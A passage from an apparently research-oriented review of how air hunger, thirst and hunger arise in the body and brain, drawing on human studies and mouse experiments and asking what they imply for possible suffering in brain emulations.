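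The later studies are better evidence about air hunger because they measured the feeling directly and varied carbon dioxide. The older studies still suggest that signals from the diaphragm may add to the discomfort of a breath-hold.

### Relief from the lungs

Flume and colleagues' recording, which showed that a few breaths of bad air made a second breath-hold possible, repeated an experiment Ward Fowler published in 1954. At the breakpoint, Fowler's eight volunteers took eight breaths of almost the same gas that Flume and colleagues used, and could immediately hold their breath for another 20 seconds. After eight more breaths, they did it a third time. Fowler measured carbon dioxide in three of the volunteers. It rose from 47 mmHg at the first breakpoint to 52 at the third, while the oxygen in their blood kept falling.

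The usual explanation is that the lungs stretched. Nerve endings called slowly adapting pulmonary stretch receptors fire as the lungs fill, and the vagus nerves carry their signals to the brainstem. But Fowler's result alone doesn't prove this. According to Parkes, people can also manage a second breath-hold after trying to breathe in against a closed airway, and nine patients with transplanted lungs could do it too. In an article for Physiology News, Parkes suggests that the volunteers gained extra seconds by relaxing the diaphragm.

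Experiments with ventilators give clearer evidence because they can change the size of each breath without changing the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. In 1992, Harold Manning and colleagues kept carbon dioxide raised and constant in five quadriplegic patients while switching between their usual breath size and a smaller one. In four of the five, smaller breaths caused much stronger air hunger. The patients said it felt almost the same as the air hunger they'd had from carbon dioxide alone. Because they had no sensation from the chest wall, the signals that relieved air hunger at the usual breath size must have come from the lungs or the upper airways.

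Heart-lung transplants roughly test the reverse case, because the operation cuts the nerves to the lungs but leaves sensation in the chest wall. *Air Hunger* compiles data in which larger breaths gave transplant patients less relief than they gave healthy people or quadriplegics. This suggests that the lungs matter more than the chest wall. Parshall and colleagues point out that nerves grow back into transplanted lungs quite quickly, so some of the relief credited to the chest wall may have come from the lungs.

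A ventilator can relieve air hunger without the breathing muscles doing the work. In *Self-control of level of mechanical ventilation to minimize CO2 induced air hunger*, six healthy adults with carbon dioxide at 46 mmHg adjusted a ventilator until their air hunger went away. When they breathed for themselves, they took 17 percent more air than they had needed from the machine. Bloch-Salisbury and colleagues (1998), in *Self-Control and External Control of Mechanical Ventilation Give Equal Air Hunger Relief*, found that larger breaths helped healthy people and ventilator patients as much when the experimenter chose them as when the participants did. A simulated body might therefore relieve air hunger by sending the right stretch signals, even if the emulated brain had not ordered the breath.

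Frederic Eldridge and Zibin Chen may have recorded the same relief in the brains of paralysed cats. A cell in the midbrain was silent while the ventilator ran and became active when they paused it. After they cut both vagus nerves, which carry signals from the lungs, the cell stayed active whether the ventilator was running or not. Nobody knows whether relief in people takes place in the brainstem, the cortex or both, since stretch signals reach both.

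The relief might also be useful as a treatment. *Inhaled furosemide for relief of air hunger versus sense of breathing effort* tested furosemide, a drug that makes rats' stretch receptors more sensitive. In principle, each breath should then relieve more air hunger.

### How much carbon dioxide it takes

Banzett and colleagues (1996), in *Stimulus-Response Characteristics of CO2-Induced Air Hunger*, measured air hunger in 16 healthy people whose resting carbon dioxide averaged 39 mmHg. In two of the three conditions, a ventilator supplied twice as much air as they would breathe at rest. The researchers set carbon dioxide to several levels in random order and held each for five minutes.

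| Condition | Air hunger begins | Air hunger becomes intolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ventilator, extra oxygen | 43 mmHg | 50 mmHg |
| Fixed ventilator, low oxygen (60 to 75 mmHg) | 41 mmHg | 48 mmHg |
| Free breathing, extra oxygen | 48 mmHg | about 62 mmHg (extrapolated) |

With the ventilator fixed and plenty of oxygen, air hunger went from first noticeable to intolerable over a carbon dioxide rise of only 7 mmHg. If the increase is roughly even, each extra mmHg adds about 14 percent of the scale. Free breathing raised the threshold by 5 mmHg and halved the sensitivity, so each mmHg added only about 7 percent. The last figure in the table is calculated from these two changes and assumes that air hunger keeps rising at a steady rate. On the same assumption, carbon dioxide of 50 mmHg would be intolerable on the fixed ventilator but reach only about 14 percent of the scale in someone free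 to breathe.

Air hunger thus depends heavily on whether breathing can increase when the drive to breathe does. The volunteers on the ventilator were getting twice as much air as they needed at rest, but they still felt air hunger when their brainstems increased that drive. The same could happen in an emulation whose simulated body breathes at a fixed rate, even if that rate seems generous.

People varied widely in when air hunger began and how much they could tolerate. These differences did not correlate well with how strongly each person's breathing responded to carbon dioxide. If air hunger simply copied the drive to breathe, people with a stronger drive should feel it sooner. People may use the rating scale differently, or their brains may turn the same drive into more or less distress. Either way, the drive to breathe predicts changes in air hunger within one person better than differences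 between people.

The rule also leaves out time. *Air Hunger* reproduces an experiment in which researchers suddenly changed the size of six volunteers' breaths while keeping their blood gases steady. The stretch receptors responded fully to the first new breath, but the volunteers' ratings of their air hunger lagged. The brain seems to smooth the signal over several breaths, so one larger breath doesn't end air hunger at once.

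People also adapt to a higher carbon dioxide level over days. Four ventilator patients were used to a level of 27 mmHg, far below normal. Researchers slowly raised it to 41 mmHg over one to three days without changing the ventilator, and the patients' air hunger response shifted to the new level. Part of the shift may have taken place in the blood, because the kidneys gradually offset the acidity that carbon dioxide causes. An emulation would not reliably adapt this way unless its programmers had modelled the chemistry involved.

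Anxiety can have the opposite effect. *Dyspnea*, a chapter in a physiology textbook, describes a vicious circle in which air hunger causes anxiety, anxiety strengthens the drive to breathe, and the stronger drive worsens the air hunger. This can happen to people with anxiety disorders even when their lungs are healthy and their blood is normal. In terms of the rule, their drive to breathe has increased although their bodies need no more air.

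### Need without air hunger

People with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a rare inborn disorder, do not breathe more when their carbon dioxide rises. Shea, Andres and colleagues (1993), in *Respiratory sensations in subjects who lack a ventilatory response to CO2*, studied five patients aged 8 to 17. The patients felt no discomfort when they inhaled carbon dioxide or held their breath for as long as they could. Parkes adds that they held their breath almost twice as long as other children their age, and that the experimenters had to tell four of the five to stop.

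The patients could feel breathless. When three of them exercised hard, all three reported something like shortness of breath, and their breathing increased nearly as much as that of healthy children.

Shea and colleagues offered two explanations. Air hunger might come straight from the chemical sensors, which don't work properly in these patients, while breathlessness in exercise comes from the limbs or from the brain regions that control movement. Or both feelings could come from copies of the brainstem's breathing command, which exercise strengthens in these patients but carbon dioxide does not. Their results did not show which explanation was right. Moosavi and colleagues later found that low oxygen and high carbon dioxide cause equal air hunger when they drive breathing equally, which supports the second explanation.

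Low oxygen can also cause little breathlessness. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors saw patients with dangerously low oxygen who did not complain of breathlessness. De Vito (2021), in *Possible Role of Corollary Discharge in Lack of Dyspnea*, notes that these included some of the most critically ill patients, even though their breathing and heartbeat were fast. Researchers have suggested that the virus damages brain regions involved in breathlessness, such as the insula, or that inflammation dulls the feeling.

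Ordinary physiology may be enough to explain many of these cases. Someone who is short of oxygen but can still move air breathes more, which removes carbon dioxide and so weakens the drive to breathe. The bigger breaths also stretch the lungs. Moderate oxygen loss adds little drive anyway. In the 1996 experiment by Banzett's group, an oxygen pressure of 60 to 75 mmHg shifted the air hunger curve by only 2 mmHg of carbon dioxide. But doctors would need to measure drive and breathing in individual patients to rule out an effect of the virus on the brain.

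Bailey and colleagues argue that when oxygen falls severely, the carotid bodies produce a very strong and distressing drive to breathe. They say that marked breathlessness requires a fall in oxygen of roughly 40 to 50 mmHg, compared with a rise in carbon dioxide of roughly 10 mmHg. They dispute the claim that people who breathe pure nitrogen die peacefully because their carbon dioxide does not build up, citing witnesses to nitrogen executions in Alabama who described prisoners gasping and straining against their restraints for several minutes.

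Witnesses cannot tell how long a prisoner was conscious or distinguish air hunger from terror. The chest straps may also have kept the prisoners' lungs from expanding, which would have made air hunger worse. Still, laboratory evidence supports the physiological argument. Low oxygen causes little air hunger when it barely raises the drive to breathe or when the person can breathe freely in response. When breathing cannot keep up with the drive, low oxygen causes as much air hunger as carbon dioxide does at the same level of drive.

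## How do the body and brain produce thirst and hunger?

Thirst and hunger begin when small groups of cells in the brain detect a change in the blood. Switching these cells on makes mice drink or eat even when they need neither water nor food. Mice will also work to switch the thirst cells off, which suggests that these cells produce something unpleasant. The evidence for this is weaker for the hunger cells, and some of it suggests that their activity is rewarding instead. Both kinds of cell become less active before the blood has recovered, because signals from the eyes, nose, mouth and gut reach them first.

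Almost everything known about the individual cells comes from mice, which can't report what they feel, so the evidence about the feelings of thirst and hunger comes mostly from people, especially patients in whom one of the signals has failed.

### Sensing a lack of water

As the body loses water, its blood becomes more concentrated. In *Thirst*, Leib, Zimmerman and Knight (2016) explain that people feel thirstier as this concentration rises, and that the brain senses it directly. Physiologists measure the concentration in milliosmoles per kilogram (mOsm/kg), a count of dissolved particles that is normally about 290 in people. *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation to obtain water*, a study of monkeys, cites experiments in which drinking began after an infusion of salt water raised the concentration by about 10 mOsm/kg, or 3 to 4 percent.

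The sensors are in the lamina terminalis, a thin strip of tissue beside one of the brain's fluid-filled spaces. This strip contains three connected structures: the subfornical organ (SFO), the organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis (OVLT) and the median preoptic nucleus (MnPO). A barrier keeps many substances in the blood away from most brain cells, but the SFO and OVLT lie outside it and can sample the blood directly. The MnPO combines their signals. Animals with a damaged OVLT do not start drinking when their blood becomes too concentrated.

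The body can also lose fluid without its blood becoming more concentrated, for example through bleeding. The kidneys then release an enzyme that helps produce angiotensin II, a hormone that raises blood pressure and causes thirst.

Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, tested how the SFO responds to both kinds of loss. They made its thirst cells produce a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre in five awake mice. Injecting a strong salt solution activated the cells quickly, and so did an equally concentrated solution of mannitol, a sugar alcohol, so the cells were responding to concentration and not to sodium itself. Drugs that lowered blood volume or pressure activated the cells more slowly. Blocking angiotensin abolished these slower responses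 but left the response to salt intact.

The thirst cells therefore receive at least two separate deficit signals. They also seem to be necessary for drinking. Mice that had gone without water overnight stopped drinking when the researchers silenced these cells, and started again about two minutes after the silencing ended. Earlier experimenters who destroyed the whole SFO saw weaker effects. *Neural circuits underlying thirst and fluid homeostasis* (Zimmerman, Leib and Knight, 2017) reports that the SFO also contains cells that suppress drinking, which is perhaps why.

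### Sensing a lack of food

The AgRP neurons are in the arcuate nucleus, at the bottom of the hypothalamus. Switching these cells on makes fed mice eat voraciously, and silencing or destroying them makes mice largely stop eating.

Three hormones strongly influence AgRP neurons. The stomach releases ghrelin mostly when it is empty, and ghrelin excites the neurons. Fat cells release leptin roughly in proportion to the body's fat stores, and the pancreas releases insulin mainly after meals. According to *Obesity* (2021), a review of how the condition develops, leptin and insulin continuously inhibit AgRP neurons, and fasting lowers both. Hunger therefore depends partly on ghrelin rising and partly on leptin and insulin falling. If a simulated body supplied no leptin or insulin, an emulated brain would probably respond as if the body were starving, though nobody has tried this.

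In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) injected awake mice with ghrelin. The activity signal from the AgRP neurons began to rise about half a minute later, and within five minutes it was 71 percent above its starting level. Neighbouring POMC neurons, which suppress eating, became less active.

### Mice work to switch off their thirst cells

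An animal might drink because thirst is unpleasant, because thirst makes water more enjoyable, or almost by reflex, without feeling much. Researchers can test whether thirst is unpleasant by switching on the thirst cells and seeing whether the animal tries to switch them off.

In *Thirst-associated preoptic neurons encode an aversive motivational drive*, Allen, DeNardo and colleagues (2017) kept mice without water for 48 hours and genetically labelled the MnPO cells that became active. The labelled cells then produced a light-sensitive protein, so the researchers could make them fire by sending pulses of light down an optical fibre, a technique called optogenetics. Mice that had already drunk their fill began to drink when the light came on and stopped when it went off. Faster pulses made them drink more.

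When the light came on in only one part of an enclosure, the mice avoided that part. In another test, the light stayed on almost constantly, but the mice could pause it for 20 seconds by pressing a lever. They learned to press it and kept pressing throughout the half-hour sessions, more often when the light pulsed faster. Stimulation had no such effect in control mice, whose cells had been labelled when the mice had plenty of water.

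In *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement*, Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues (2017) found the same in all three parts of the lamina terminalis. Their mice could press a lever to stop the stimulation for 10 seconds. On average, they pressed it 850 times to stop stimulation of the MnPO, 169 times for the SFO and 134 times for the OVLT. The difference fits the idea that the MnPO combines signals from the other two.

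These experiments are good evidence that activity in the thirst cells is unpleasant for mice, or at least that mice are strongly motivated to end it. The groups were small, with five mice in each of Allen's main tests, but two laboratories got the same result at about the same time. The control mice also make it unlikely that the light or the surgery caused the avoidance. Natural thirst may feel different, because the light makes many cells fire together at a rate the researchers choose.

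Leib and colleagues also found that mice can drink eagerly in response to stimulation they don't avoid. They stimulated the MnPO cells' connections to three other regions, one at a time, and the mice drank eagerly in each case. The mice avoided stimulation of the connections to two regions in the hypothalamus, but not of the connections to the paraventricular thalamus. They would not press a lever to stop stimulation of any single pathway. The researchers suggest that the unpleasantness may be spread across several pathways, so that each produces too little to make a mouse press the lever. Eager drinking is therefore weak evidence of distress in a mouse or an emulation.

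Drinking can also be rewarding. *Temporally and Spatially Distinct Thirst Satiation Signals*, a study from Yuki Oka's laboratory at Caltech, measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in mice. Dopamine rose when thirsty mice drank, but not when the researchers suppressed the thirst circuit directly. This suggests that relief from thirst and the pleasure of drinking depend on partly separate brain activity.

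### Are hunger cells unpleasant or rewarding?

*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley, Xu and colleagues, 2015) reports several tests of whether mice dislike activity in their AgRP neurons. In one, well-fed mice ate two calorie-free gels with different flavours, and light activated their AgRP neurons while they ate one of them. The mice came to like that flavour less. In another, the researchers gave hungry mice a drug that silenced these neurons while the mice ate one of the flavours, and the mice came to like that flavour more.

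The results were similar for places. Hungry mice spent more time in a chamber where the researchers had silenced their AgRP neurons, even though it contained no food. Well-fed mice had no preference, presumably because their AgRP neurons were already fairly quiet. Over several sessions, other well-fed mice learned to avoid a chamber where light activated these neurons. Mice also avoided cues that the researchers had paired with activity in SFO thirst neurons.

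The dislike was mild, however. Confining mice to a chamber during stimulation did not reliably make them avoid the chamber. The mice would not press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to stop the stimulation, and hungry mice would not do so to silence their AgRP neurons. Betley and colleagues concluded that AgRP activity is much less aversive than a stimulus such as an electric shock.

They also tested whether hunger cells drive an animal to work for food by making food more rewarding or by creating an unpleasant state that eating relieves. Well-fed mice pressed a lever for food while light kept their AgRP neurons active. The light continued even when the mice ate, so eating could not quiet the cells. Over 15 sessions, the stimulated mice's pressing fell almost to the level of mice without stimulation, while truly hungry mice kept pressing. If the cells made food more rewarding, the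 stimulated mice should have kept pressing too. They still ate as much as before when food was free, so they had not lost interest in food or stopped responding to the light. They may have learned that working for food brought no relief.

The best evidence for reward comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*. They gave well-fed mice a lever that switched their AgRP neurons on for five seconds. Mice trained with food available pressed it often, even in a later test without food, but stopped when the lever no longer activated the neurons. Mice trained without food hardly pressed at all, so activity in the cells was not rewarding by itself. The mice trained with food seem to have learned to value the activity because it made the food they were eating more attractive, somewhat as a person might skip lunch to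 enjoy a good dinner more.

Chen and colleagues also found that mice came to prefer a flavour if their AgRP neurons were stimulated before the mice ate it. This looks like the opposite of Betley's result, but Betley's mice ate while the cells were firing, and Chen's ate after the firing had stopped. Chen and colleagues think the earlier activity made the flavour more rewarding. The mice might instead have liked the flavour because it arrived just as an unpleasant state ended. The flavour test can't distinguish between these explanations.

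*Obesity* describes it as still controversial whether AgRP neurons drive eating through reward or through the relief of discomfort, and suggests that the effect of their activity may depend on whether food is available. This fits most of the results. Their activity seems mildly unpleasant when there is nothing to eat, and it makes food more attractive when there is. For an emulation, the main worry would be hunger signals in a simulated world without food.

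People in the Minnesota Starvation Experiment suffered badly from hunger over months, whereas the mouse experiments activated one group of cells for minutes or hours at a time. Starvation also changes hormones, body temperature and many other parts of the brain. The mice's reluctance to press a lever therefore doesn't show that a starving animal feels only slight discomfort.

### Thirst fades before the water arrives

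Although thirst fades before the body has absorbed the water, animals stop drinking at about the right amount, as Ryan (2018), in *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*, points out. Zimmerman and colleagues' recordings help to explain how. When thirsty mice got water, activity in their SFO thirst cells began to fall at the first lick and returned to its resting level within a minute or so. It stopped falling whenever a mouse paused, and the mice stopped drinking when it reached the resting level. Five minutes after the water arrived, the concentration of their blood had not measurably changed. (Brain scans of people had missed such rapid changes, perhaps because scans cannot separate the SFO's different cell types.)

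The cells did not respond to the sight of water or to licking an empty bottle, even when a mouse licked it several hundred times. Cold water quietened them more per lick than warm water did, and a piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth also quietened them. This may be why sucking ice relieves thirst so quickly, and why the intensive care patient calmed down after a single ice cube.

Strong salt water, which makes dehydration worse, also quietened the thirst cells at first, but their activity began to rise again after about a minute. In a 2019 follow-up, Zimmerman and colleagues traced this correction to a gut signal that depends on how concentrated the swallowed fluid is. Thirst thus has a fast relief signal from the mouth and throat and a slower, corrective one from the gut. Zachary Knight, whose laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, made these recordings, told Scientific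 American that "the logic is very similar in both systems", meaning thirst and hunger.

Allen and colleagues slowed thirsty mice's drinking by making them press a lever for each small portion of water. Activity in the MnPO then fell gradually over many minutes, and more slowly still when each portion took six presses. So the cells seem to respond to the total amount of water an animal has drunk, and one sip does not switch them off.

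Thirst can also begin before the body needs water. When Zimmerman and colleagues gave hungry mice food but no water, the thirst cells became more active as soon as the mice began to eat, and their activity levelled off within 15 minutes. The blood became more concentrated only later. Silencing the cells made the mice drink much less with their meal, but they ate no less.

A brain may have to learn how much relief a mouthful of water should bring. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) used sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but the water is never absorbed. Sham drinking suppressed thirst and reduced the activity of the thirst cells for tens of minutes, in proportion to how much the animal drank. This effect came from water passing through the mouth, and licking or swallowing alone did not produce it. The effect faded after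 repeated sham drinking. Liu and colleagues conclude that the quick relief is a learned prediction that the body will soon have more water.

If people learn this relief in the same way, an emulation of an adult would start out with it, because the copied brain would already store the learning. But if its simulated body delivered the taste and feel of water without ever diluting its simulated blood, the relief might fade with each drink. This is speculative, because it depends on how well the emulation reproduces learning and on how similar people are to laboratory animals.

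### Hunger cells quieten at the sight of food

Hunger cells respond even earlier than thirst cells. In Chen and colleagues' 2015 recordings, AgRP activity in hungry mice began to fall the moment food appeared, and on average 96 percent of the fall happened before the first bite. A rubber stopper about the size of a food pellet had almost no effect. Peanut butter caused a larger fall than ordinary food and reduced activity even in mice that had already eaten.

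The cells' activity fell almost as fast, though somewhat less, when the mice could see and smell peanut butter in a container but not reach it. Activity recovered when the researchers took the food away.

Most people feel hungrier when they see and smell a good meal, and mice eat eagerly even after their AgRP neurons have gone quiet. To help explain this, Chen and colleagues (2016) stimulated the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then stopped the stimulation and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after a night without food. Even a single minute of stimulation increased eating, and the effect was only slightly weaker after a half-hour delay. The drive to eat therefore persists somewhere else in the brain after the AgRP neurons go quiet.

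Thirst cells have no such lasting effect. In the same study, stimulating the SFO for an hour before water became available did not make mice drink more, and they drank only while the cells were active. Activity in the thirst cells is therefore a fairly good guide to how much a mouse wants to drink at that moment, whereas a mouse with low activity in its AgRP neurons may still be hungry.

AgRP neurons stay quiet for long only when calories reach the gut. In 2017, separate American teams led by Knight and Nicholas Betley put liquid food directly into the stomachs of hungry mice. AgRP activity fell in proportion to the calories, even though the mice had not seen or tasted any food. Seeing or tasting food without getting calories from it quietened the cells only briefly.

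### Hunger without leptin

A few children are born unable to make working leptin. In 1997, researchers in Cambridge including Sadaf Farooqi and Stephen O'Rahilly described two severely obese young cousins with a mutation in the leptin gene. They were born at a normal weight but soon became constantly hungry, demanding food and becoming distressed when adults refused it.

Their bodies had very large stores of energy, but their brains received no leptin to signal this. The absence of leptin seems to act much like starvation. The results of treatment support this explanation. In 1999, the Cambridge group reported giving daily leptin injections to one of the cousins, a nine-year-old girl who weighed about 94 kg. Her appetite fell sharply, and she lost about 16 kg in a year.

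Other people make plenty of leptin but have a mutation in the receptor that detects it. They are also extremely hungry from early childhood, and leptin injections do not help them. So a person can be extremely hungry either because leptin is missing or because the brain can't detect it. Simulating the right amount of leptin would not relieve this hunger in an emulation that lacked working leptin receptors.

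These conditions are very rare, and leptin acts on many cells besides the AgRP neurons. But the cases are unusually convincing because replacing one hormone removed most of the excess hunger. They are also the closest human example of a brain responding as if the body had no food when it has plenty.

### When swallowed food or water drains away

Physiologists have used sham feeding and sham drinking since the 19th century. Claude Bernard opened a horse's gullet so that the water it drank ran out again, and the horse kept drinking until it was tired. In Ivan Pavlov's laboratory, dogs would eat for hours as the food fell out of an opening in the neck. These animals tasted, chewed and swallowed, but they got no signals from a full stomach and gut, and their bodies received no water or energy.

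Sham drinking does bring some relief. In 1939 the American physiologist Robert Bellows reported that thirsty dogs with an opened gullet drank more than they needed, stopped for a while and then began again. When he put water straight into their stomachs, they still drank if offered more immediately, but not if they had to wait about 15 minutes. Water passing through the mouth and throat relieved thirst quickly but only temporarily, while the relief from water in the gut was slower and lasted longer.

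Rats that eat while a tube drains their stomachs often take very large meals too. The first such meal is usually smaller than later ones, which suggests that the rats at first expect the food to fill them and then learn that it doesn't. This resembles the fading relief that Liu and colleagues found with water. *The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, San Francisco, adds that early fullness in rats whose stomachs are drained this way depends on detecting calories in the mouth, not just sweetness.

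The animals in the sham experiments really were short of food or water, so these experiments separate feeling from need less cleanly than leptin deficiency does. But they show that swallowing alone can't give lasting relief from hunger or thirst. An emulation that could eat and drink but whose simulated body had no working gut would be in a similar position to Pavlov's dogs.

### Hunger during intravenous feeding

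Patients whose intestines don't work can receive all their nutrients through a vein. Some of them still feel hungry or long to eat, even when the infusion gives them enough energy. Their blood contains sugar, fats and amino acids, and their insulin rises in response to the sugar. But they lack the relief signals that food normally produces on its way to the blood: taste, chewing, swallowing, the stretch of the stomach, and the nerve and hormone signals from a gut that contains food.

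This evidence is less clear than the evidence on leptin. Many patients on intravenous feeding are too ill or nauseated to feel hungry. Others may miss the pleasure and company of meals, which is different from the discomfort of an empty stomach. Nutrients in the blood also reduce appetite somewhat, since people usually eat less by mouth while they receive them. The safest conclusion is that meeting the body's need for energy does not reliably remove hunger when the usual relief signals are missing.

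The mouse experiments make this plausible. Food in the stomach makes the AgRP neurons less active even when the mouse never tastes it, so the gut plays an important part in relieving hunger. Intravenous feeding bypasses the gut. Programming an emulation so that it only kept its simulated blood sugar at a healthy level would be similar to feeding it intravenously.

### Too little and too much thirst

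Some people lose their thirst, a condition called adipsia, after damage to the hypothalamus or the nearby lamina terminalis, for example from a tumour or from surgery on a burst artery at the base of the brain. Their blood can become dangerously concentrated without making them want to drink, so they have to drink on a schedule. Much like the animals with a damaged OVLT, they lack the deficit signal, so they can die from lack of water without suffering from thirst.

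Healthy older people often have a weaker form of the same problem. In 1984, Paddy Phillips and colleagues kept seven older men and seven young men without water for 24 hours. The older men's blood became more concentrated than the young men's, yet they felt less thirsty and drank less afterwards. Their deficit signal was probably too weak, or their brains responded to it less.

Thirst can also exceed the body's need for water. Many people with heart failure are very thirsty even though their bodies hold too much fluid. A weak heart pumps less blood to the kidneys, which respond as if the body had lost fluid and cause more angiotensin, a hormone that stimulates thirst, to be produced. Dry mouth, drugs that increase urination and limits on drinking may add to the thirst, so angiotensin probably isn't the only cause.

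Extreme thirst can be an accurate signal that the body needs water. In diabetes insipidus, the kidneys can't hold on to enough water, either because the brain releases too little of the hormone vasopressin or because the kidneys don't respond to it. Patients may drink many litres a day to replace the water they lose.

People with primary polydipsia drink far more than they need, sometimes enough to dilute their blood dangerously. The condition is most common in people with schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders, and it probably has several causes. Some patients feel thirsty at blood concentrations that would not make other people thirsty. Others drink out of habit, because of a delusion, or to relieve a dry mouth, and may not be unusually thirsty. Nobody has identified a single missing signal that explains all cases.

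Mice can drink too much when they lose part of the signal that drinking is under way. Vineet Augustine's doctoral thesis at Caltech describes cells in the MnPO that become active as soon as a mouse starts to drink and directly quieten the thirst cells in the SFO. The MnPO cells respond to swallowed liquid but not to solid food, and they stop when drinking stops. When Augustine disabled them, the mice drank too much, even though their thirst cells could still detect a lack of water.

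## Does the distress arise in the insula or in the brainstem?

Researchers disagree about which parts of the brain produce the feelings of air hunger, thirst and hunger, rather than detect the lack or organise the response. People can probably have such feelings without an insula, although damage there seems to weaken air hunger. It is much less certain that the brainstem and nearby regions can produce them without any cortex.

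The answer matters for emulations because developers may build only part of a brain. If the distress requires the insula, an emulated brainstem and hypothalamus with nothing above them could struggle for air without suffering. If regions below the cortex are enough, that small emulation might suffer, and removing the insula from a larger one would not prevent distress. (Both statements assume that software can feel something, which is a separate question.)

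### Two views

The neuroanatomist A. D. Craig gave the insula the central role. Craig traced the thin nerve fibres that carry information about temperature, chemistry and damage from all over the body. In Denton and colleagues' summary of this account, the signals converge on the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem, and also travel through the thalamus to the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. On this account, activity in the insula and anterior cingulate produces a sensation and a motivation simultaneously. In Craig's later work, signals reach the back of the insula first. Towards the front of the insula, the brain combines them with information about emotions and surroundings, and they become a conscious feeling.

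Other researchers think the feeling starts lower in the brain. *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (Damasio, Damasio and Tranel, 2013) proposes that regions below the cortex generate basic feelings, and that the cortex repeats them and connects them with decisions and imagination. *The nature of feelings* (Damasio and Carvalho, 2013) adds that a feeling requires the brain to map the state of the body, and that wakefulness and signal strength probably matter too. In 2007, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker made a stronger claim, arguing that the upper brainstem can support consciousness without any cortex.

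Denton agrees with Merker that the older brain regions matter most, but thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus produce primordial emotions, such as thirst, together with the oldest parts of the cortex, including the cingulate and the insula. Evidence that thirst activates the insula therefore doesn't count against Denton's account. Evidence that people can feel thirst with no cortex at all would support Merker's account more than Denton's.

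### The first form of consciousness

Denton and colleagues also claim that primordial emotions were the first form of consciousness. On this theory, early vertebrates corrected disturbances in their bodies by reflex. As the front of the brain grew, the reflex circuits connected with arousal systems and with early limbic regions, which are involved in emotion, and the animal began to feel that its life was in danger. A fish in salt water may drink purely by reflex, but an animal drying out on land has to look for water, perhaps at a place it remembers, and a feeling of thirst could drive that search.

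Gerald Edelman had a rival theory, in which consciousness began when brains could combine sights, sounds and smells into a scene. Jaak Panksepp, like Denton, traced consciousness to the brainstem, but to the circuits that control movement. Denton and colleagues reply that the sensation generally causes the intention to act. They also point to locked-in syndrome, in which damage to the front of the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, leaves a person almost completely paralysed but fully conscious.

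The locked-in patients are weaker evidence than they seem, because they lose the pathways that carry commands to the muscles but may keep the circuits that plan movements. The theory as a whole rests mostly on plausibility. Thirst helps an animal survive, but an unconscious process that produced the same search for water would help just as much, and scans of living people cannot show what the first conscious animals felt. Denton's claim about where thirst arises in people could still be right even if his account of evolution is wrong.

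### Scans of thirst and hunger

Denton, Shade and colleagues (1999), in *Neuroimaging of genesis and satiation of thirst*, scanned ten men with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure blood flow in the brain. An infusion of salt water more than three times as concentrated as blood plasma made the men thirsty. They rinsed their mouths without swallowing, then drank as much as they wanted. At peak thirst, activity had risen in 13 places and fallen in nine. The affected regions included the cingulate cortex, insula, thalamus, amygdala and midbrain.

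Rinsing reduced the men's thirst by about a third. Drinking ended it within three minutes, well before the water could dilute their blood. One area at the front of the cingulate cortex stayed active after the rinse but not after the drink. The researchers suggested that this area may have an important role in conscious thirst, because its activity followed the feeling rather than the state of the blood.

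A later experiment used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen and shows finer detail. Denton and colleagues report that drinking caused a large, rapid fall in the signal from the anterior cingulate, but no change in the signal from the lamina terminalis, which contains the thirst sensors. This seems to separate an unconscious sensor from a conscious feeling, but in mice, thirst cells in the lamina terminalis quickly become less active when the animal drinks. If human thirst cells do the same and fMRI did not detect it, then activity follows the feeling in the lamina terminalis as well as in the cingulate.

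Becker, Flaisch and colleagues (2017), in *From Thirst to Satiety*, gave thirsty people water in small portions in the scanner until they wanted no more. The response declined steadily with each portion in the middle of the cingulate cortex and in the right posterior insula. The water also became less pleasant, so the decline may reflect how much people valued the water rather than how thirsty they felt.

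*Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* combines fMRI with a statistical model of how regions influence one another. It concludes that the median preoptic nucleus, part of the lamina terminalis, detects the need for water and then, through several large networks, affects the intention to drink. That order fits the mouse experiments, but this kind of model can't prove that activity in one region causes activity in the next.

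Hunger activates a similarly wide set of brain regions. Denton and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Tataranni and colleagues in which hunger activated the hypothalamus, insula, anterior cingulate and cerebellum, among other regions. They also report their own early results from 15 people who ate their fill after an 18-hour fast. Scans taken straight after the meal, compared with scans taken 90 minutes later, showed activity mainly in the midbrain, brainstem and cerebellum. These scans show the brain during satisfaction, so they provide little evidence about the distress of hunger.

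### Scans of air hunger

Air hunger is hard to study with scans based on blood flow because carbon dioxide widens blood vessels in the brain, which can look like a change in brain activity. Banzett and colleagues avoided this problem in *Breathlessness in humans activates insular cortex* (2000) by restricting healthy volunteers' breathing while holding their blood gases constant. Severe air hunger activated the insula.

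Three papers published together the next year came from one team and probably describe the same nine volunteers, so they are not three independent results. *Neuroimaging of cerebral activations and deactivations associated with hypercapnia* (Brannan, Liotti and colleagues, 2001) compared breathing extra carbon dioxide with breathing a nitrogen-oxygen mixture through the same equipment. Activity increased in the pons, midbrain, hypothalamus, amygdala and anterior insula, and fell in the prefrontal cortex and parts of the cingulate. The images did not include the medulla, so they could not have shown activity in the cells that generate the respiratory drive.

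Liotti, Brannan and colleagues (2001), in *Brain responses associated with consciousness of breathlessness (air hunger)*, kept carbon dioxide constant while volunteers breathed through either a face mask or a mouthpiece. The volunteers felt more air hunger with the mask. Brain activity also differed between the two conditions in many of the same regions, including the midbrain, hypothalamus, amygdala, cingulate and insula.

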